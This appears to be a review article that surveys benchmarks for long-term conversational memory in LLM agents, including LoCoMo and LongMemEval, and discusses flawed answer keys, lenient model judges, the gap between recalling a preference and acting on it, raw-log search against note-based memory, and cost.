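*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, one of the two standard tests of this kind. The researchers gave pairs of language-model agents different personalities and timelines of life events, had them chat over as many as 35 sessions, and then had people correct the inconsistencies. According to *AMA* (2026), the version now in common use has 1,540 questions about ten conversations of roughly 16,600 tokens each. Just over half need a single fact, and the rest involve combining several facts, working out dates or adding general knowledge.

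The other standard test, *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), is closer to how people talk to an assistant. Each of its 500 questions concerns something the user or the assistant said in passing. For example, a user who has just bought a car mentions it only while asking for help with car insurance. The experimenters mix the relevant chats with dozens of unrelated ones, producing a history of about 115,000 tokens for each question in the usual version, LongMemEval-S.

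### A question about Hawaii

Maharana and colleagues originally scored answers by the words they shared with a reference answer, which penalises correct answers that use different words. Most experimenters now have another language model judge each answer. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the instructions for LoCoMo's judge. They include the sample question "Do you remember what I got the last time I went to Hawaii?", for which the correct answer is a shell necklace. The judge is told to be generous and accept any answer that touches on the same topic, so "you bought some jewellery" might pass.

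Fu and colleagues compared their memory system, SOMEM, with six others and with a model that read the whole history. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning turned off, answered the questions in every case. A third test, BEAM-100K, uses histories of roughly 100,000 tokens and gives partial credit for incomplete answers.

| Method | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S | BEAM-100K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full history | 84.2% | 65.8% | 50.9% |
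| SOMEM | 89.0% | 76.5% | 54.0% |
| E-mem | 86.3% | 65.2% | 43.4% |
| Mem0 | 80.3% | 72.8% | 49.0% |
| LightMem | 78.0% | 74.5% | 43.5% |
| Nemori | 72.5% | 66.4% | 48.0% |
| A-Mem | 60.1% | 62.8% | 50.5% |
| MemoryOS | 56.2% | 53.0% | 48.0% |

Giving the model the full conversation history beat five of the six rival memory systems on LoCoMo, three on LongMemEval-S and all six on BEAM-100K. Full histories similarly beat most memory systems on the task sequences in CL-Bench. The memory systems' ranking changes from test to test. For example, LightMem is second on LongMemEval-S but next to last on BEAM-100K.

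Other models do better with the same memory design. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, SOMEM scored 92.7% on LoCoMo and 90.2% on LongMemEval-S. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 60.6% on LongMemEval-S when it read the whole history. But Fu and colleagues don't report a full-history score for DeepSeek, so we can't tell how much of its 90.2% depends on SOMEM.

### Wrong answer keys and lenient judges

Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) found errors in 99 of LoCoMo's 1,540 reference answers. One answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the caption of the accompanying picture describes a red sports car. The car's model appears only in the search terms used to find the picture, and no memory system receives those terms.

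A system that answered every question correctly would therefore score about 93.6%. The best combination of models in Fu and colleagues' experiments scored 93.25%, about five questions short of that, so researchers can no longer use LoCoMo to distinguish the best systems from each other.

Penfield Labs also tested the judge, GPT-4o-mini, by giving it deliberately wrong answers. The judge rejected about 89% of those with a specific error, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted 63% of vague answers that identified the right topic and got none of the details. This favours a memory system that finds the right conversation but can't extract the fact.

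LongMemEval's judge looks more reliable. Its instructions require a correct answer to contain all the information in the reference answer, and its verdicts matched those of experts on 410 of 420 ordinary answers. But that check used GPT-4o, while Fu and colleagues used the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so it doesn't cover the scores in the table. They acknowledge they did not systematically check their judges against people.

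The choice of judge can affect the score more than the choice of memory system. On a version of BEAM with histories ten times as long, SOMEM passed 69% of the questions when GPT-4o-mini graded the answers and 84% when GPT-6 Sol did. People would need to grade a sample of the answers to determine which figure is more accurate. The sample should include vague and deliberately wrong answers, because a judge that grades ordinary answers well may still pass these.

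### Why a high score can mean little

Even with a perfect judge, recall tests leave out much of what makes memory difficult to use. The agent can assume that the answer is somewhere in the record. LoCoMo originally included questions with no answer, but *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) explains that experimenters usually drop them, partly because most of the systems they compare don't support them. Without these questions, an agent loses nothing by guessing. LongMemEval includes 30 unanswerable questions among its 500.

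The question also contains a clue about what to look for. A question about a trip to Hawaii supplies a good search term, but an agent planning the same person's next holiday has to realise for itself that an earlier trip might be relevant.

A stateless baseline is of little use in these tests, because a model can't guess personal details such as what a user bought in Hawaii. In *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026), four models all scored below 3% on similar questions when given no history. Nearly all of a memory system's score is therefore memory gain, even if the system is poor. Comparing the system with a model that reads the full history is much more informative.

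That comparison is possible because the histories are short. Penfield Labs argues that LongMemEval-S tests how well a system manages its context window, not long-term memory, since most current models can take in the entire history at once. It cites Mastra, whose memory system raised GPT-4o's score from 60% to 84% largely by shortening the history. The criticism is fair, but a history that fits in the window can still be hard to use. GPT-6 Luna, given the full history, correctly answered only 42% of the LongMemEval-S questions about dates and times. A gain on those questions is useful, though it may disappear with a model that reads long texts better. The longer version of LongMemEval, with 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens, is a better test of storage.

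### Remembering an allergy and planning a picnic

A correct answer to a recall question also shows only that an agent can answer when asked. Feng and colleagues tested separately whether agents remembered a preference and whether they acted on it. They worked each of 1,000 preferences from 50 invented users into a conversation in three ways. A user with hay fever might say so directly, mention sneezing in an email that needs editing, or describe symptoms that together indicate an allergy.

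For the recall test, the user asks, "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" For the action test, the user asks for a location and packing list for a spring picnic, without mentioning the allergy. The agent passes only if its answer accounts for the allergy better than a stateless baseline, which is the same model's answer to the same request without memory.

The main result is the share of remembered preferences that the agent also acts on:

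utilisation rate = (remembered and acted on) / (all remembered).

The table gives results for nine of the 16 systems, averaged over the three ways of expressing a preference. Some of the averages for remembered preferences are calculated from the published results.

| Model and memory | Remembered | Utilisation rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history | 76% | about two thirds |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, full history | 79% | 57% |
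| GPT-4o, full history | 66% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini, full history | 35% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mem0 | 60% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Self-RAG | 58% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini, search by meaning | 52% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini, search by words | 39% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Zep | 19% | 17% |

Even the best system failed to use about a third of what it recalled. Gemini recalled slightly more than Claude but used less of it, so a recall test alone would have ranked them in the wrong order for a user who wants help with plans. The histories averaged only about 30,000 tokens, so a full context window can't explain the gap between recall and use. People checked 100 of the judge's verdicts on each test. Their agreement with the judge was 0.89 for recall and 0.82 for action, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

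Health-related preferences had the lowest utilisation rate, and emotional preferences had the second lowest. Agents remembered emotional preferences better than any other type, so forgetting wasn't the main reason they failed to use them. An agent can directly use a preference for Thai food to choose a restaurant, but it is less obvious how a user's work-related stress should affect productivity advice.

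Feng and colleagues then examined the 722 cases in which GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 remembered a preference but didn't act on it. Giving the model the original conversation fixed 31% of the failures, so in those cases the memory system had not retrieved what the model needed. Stating the preference outright fixed another 53%, which suggests that the model could not infer it from the conversation. In the remaining 16%, the model didn't follow the preference even when it was stated.

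When the user had stated the preference directly, retrieval errors caused nearly half of the failures. A memory system that searches for text similar to the request can do very well at recall, because a question about allergies resembles a note about allergies. It can still miss that note when asked for a packing list, because the request doesn't resemble the note.

A high utilisation rate isn't always desirable. Feng and colleagues included only situations where the preference should matter. Liu and Ding showed in experiments that an agent can also apply preferences to factual questions where they don't belong, so a complete test would also need situations where the preference shouldn't matter.

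*RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Zhang, 2026) found that different memory designs suit different kinds of action. Zhang's deliberately simple system, BRIDGE, stores summaries of blocks of conversation and searches them by words and meaning. On LongMemEval-S and BEAM, it matched the best earlier systems within the margin of error. Zhang then wrote 100 scenarios in which the agent had to apply a remembered rule or pattern that the request didn't mention.

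No memory design was best on every kind of scenario. LangMem, which extracts separate facts, was best at applying rules. BRIDGE was best at continuing a pattern, such as a writing style the user had demonstrated, because its summaries preserved the form of the examples. BRIDGE often retrieved the right rule but the model did not follow it, and displaying the rule more prominently fixed most of these failures. With only 20 scenarios of each kind, small differences could be due to chance, but the ranking was the same with three different graders.

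### Searching the complete log

A harness can keep every conversation word for word and let the agent search it, instead of extracting facts in advance. Letta, which sells its own agent software, was early to test this approach. Aktagon's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2026) reports that Letta put LoCoMo's conversations in ordinary files and let GPT-4o-mini search them any number of times. The model scored 74.0%, compared with the 68.5% that Mem0 had reported for its own system.

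Kumar makes the strongest case for this approach. In December 2026, Kumar reported that an agent searching its own event log, including with database queries, matched or beat specialised systems on all the major memory benchmarks, and that its performance improved with more intelligent models. Kumar's explanation is that a memory system has to compress experience without knowing the future task, while an agent can search a log once it knows the question. The log never changes, and the agent can rebuild any summaries from it. Kumar published this for Hatchery, which has a product, so independent results are especially useful.

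*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Luo, 2026) compares specialised memory systems with a basic search over the raw history. The basic search came first in six of seven combinations of benchmark and model. Its lead over the best specialised system was between 0.13 and 5.53 points, so some of the wins were practically ties. Luo also gave the model everything a memory system had stored, which rules out retrieval problems. The model still did worse than with the original evidence, so the system must have lost information when it wrote its notes.

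LightMem's results on LongMemEval-S fit this explanation. It correctly answered 93% of questions about what the user had said in a single session, but only 25% of those about what the assistant had said. GPT-6 Luna, given the full history, correctly answered 96% of the questions about what the assistant had said. LightMem presumably stored little of what the assistant said, so later searches could not find it.

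Simple search can also work badly. Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna answer each of 100 LoCoMo questions after a single search. It scored 64% when the search matched words and 52% when it matched meaning, compared with 89% when it read everything. Luo's search may have done better partly because it had a second step that reordered the results. According to Engineer's Codex's *Is Grep All You Need?*, a study by the consultancy PwC found that exact text search beat search by meaning by up to 23 points on 116 LongMemEval questions, but that the same model's score varied by 16 points between harnesses. Experimenters who use plain search as a baseline should therefore put as much effort into it as into the system under test.

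Raw logs do less well on the action tests. With the same small model, Mem0 had a much higher utilisation rate than either kind of search in the table. Extracting facts in advance may help most when the record doesn't state them plainly. A search for "allergy" won't find an email about sneezing, but a model that reads the email when it arrives can write down that the user may have hay fever. A stronger model might also think to search for "sneezing". Feng and colleagues tested search only with GPT-4o-mini, so their results don't show whether Mem0 would keep its advantage with current models.

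### Notes that link to the original conversation

SOMEM saves every conversation unchanged, and the agent writes notes about it in Markdown, a simple text format. The agent decides how to group the notes and when to reorganise them. Each statement in the notes has a footnote with its date and a link to the original messages. In one example, a page on someone's work history records that they joined company A in May and moved to company B in August, with a separate source for each change.

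The harness accepts an edit only if all its links work, but it can't check whether a note is true. It then produces a timeline, a list of recent notes and an index of connections between pages. To answer a question, the agent can search the notes or the original messages and follow links between them.

Fu and colleagues removed the parts in turn, leaving the stored memory itself unchanged. These are the results for GPT-6 Luna on all 1,540 LoCoMo questions:

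| What the agent could read | Accuracy | Tokens in the final prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everything | 89.0% | 18,570 |
| Original messages only | 86.0% | 4,670 |
| Everything except the original messages | 80.3% | 17,010 |
| Everything except the list of recent notes | 87.7% | 8,280 |

Adding the notes to a search of the original messages raised the score by 2.9 points, and adding the original messages to the notes raised it by 8.6 points. Chance is unlikely to explain either gain. Removing the timeline, the recent notes or the index changed the score by at most 1.3 points, which could be due to chance.

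This is good evidence for Kumar's position, even though it comes from a team promoting a different design. An agent that searched only the raw messages scored higher than the full history and every rival memory system except E-mem, which was 0.3 points ahead. But the agent wrote its notes for use alongside the originals. If it had been told that the notes would replace them, it might have recorded more detail, and the notes alone might have scored higher than 80.3%.

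It is less clear whether better models help search more than other methods. Letta's agent scored 74% on LoCoMo by searching files with GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-6 Luna scored 86% by searching SOMEM's original messages. Mem0's score also rose by 12 points, from the originally reported 68.5% to 80.3% with GPT-6 Luna. These comparisons are rough because the harnesses differ, but they don't suggest that stronger models help search more than a specialised system.

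Fu and colleagues also had different models answer questions from the same memory:

| Model that wrote the notes | GPT-5.6 Luna answers | Gemini 3 Flash answers | DeepSeek V4 Flash answers | Qwen 3.8 Flash answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.3% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.0% | 91.2% | 93.1% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92.0% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 90.1% |

All 12 scores are within about three points of each other. Of the three models that wrote notes, only GPT-5.6 Luna did best with its own, and by less than half a point. In the earlier exchange between Llama and Qwen, changing the notes altered accuracy by 10 to 13 points. SOMEM's notes may be easier to share because any model can check the original messages. The scores are also so close to LoCoMo's ceiling that there is little room for larger differences, so repeating the exchange on a harder test would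 be more convincing.

### The cost of an answer

With SOMEM, GPT-6 Luna processed about 77,000 tokens per LoCoMo question, more than four times the length of the whole conversation, because it made several calls and reread much of the same text each time. Part of SOMEM's advantage over the full history may therefore come from extra computation, since the model with the full history had to answer in a single call.

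Running SOMEM on all of LoCoMo cost $230, about half of it for writing the notes, compared with less than $7 for Mem0. At the same prices, giving the model the entire conversation for every question would cost roughly $26. A discount for repeated text would lower SOMEM's cost to $96, but it would make the full history cheaper too. For conversations this short, SOMEM would cost several times as much as the full history and score less than five points higher.

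A memory system makes more financial sense as the history grows. At $1 per million tokens, reading a history of 1.5 million tokens would cost $1.50 per question, while SOMEM's searches on LoCoMo cost about seven cents each. But search costs can rise too. On BEAM-100K, GPT-6 Luna used about 117,000 tokens per question, at least as many as it would need to read the entire history.

Models with similar accuracy can use very different numbers of tokens. On 200 BEAM-100K questions, Qwen 3.8 Flash scored 70.8% with 204,000 tokens per question, and GLM-5.3 Flash scored 70.4% with 49,000. Accuracy alone would not show that Qwen processed about four times as much text.
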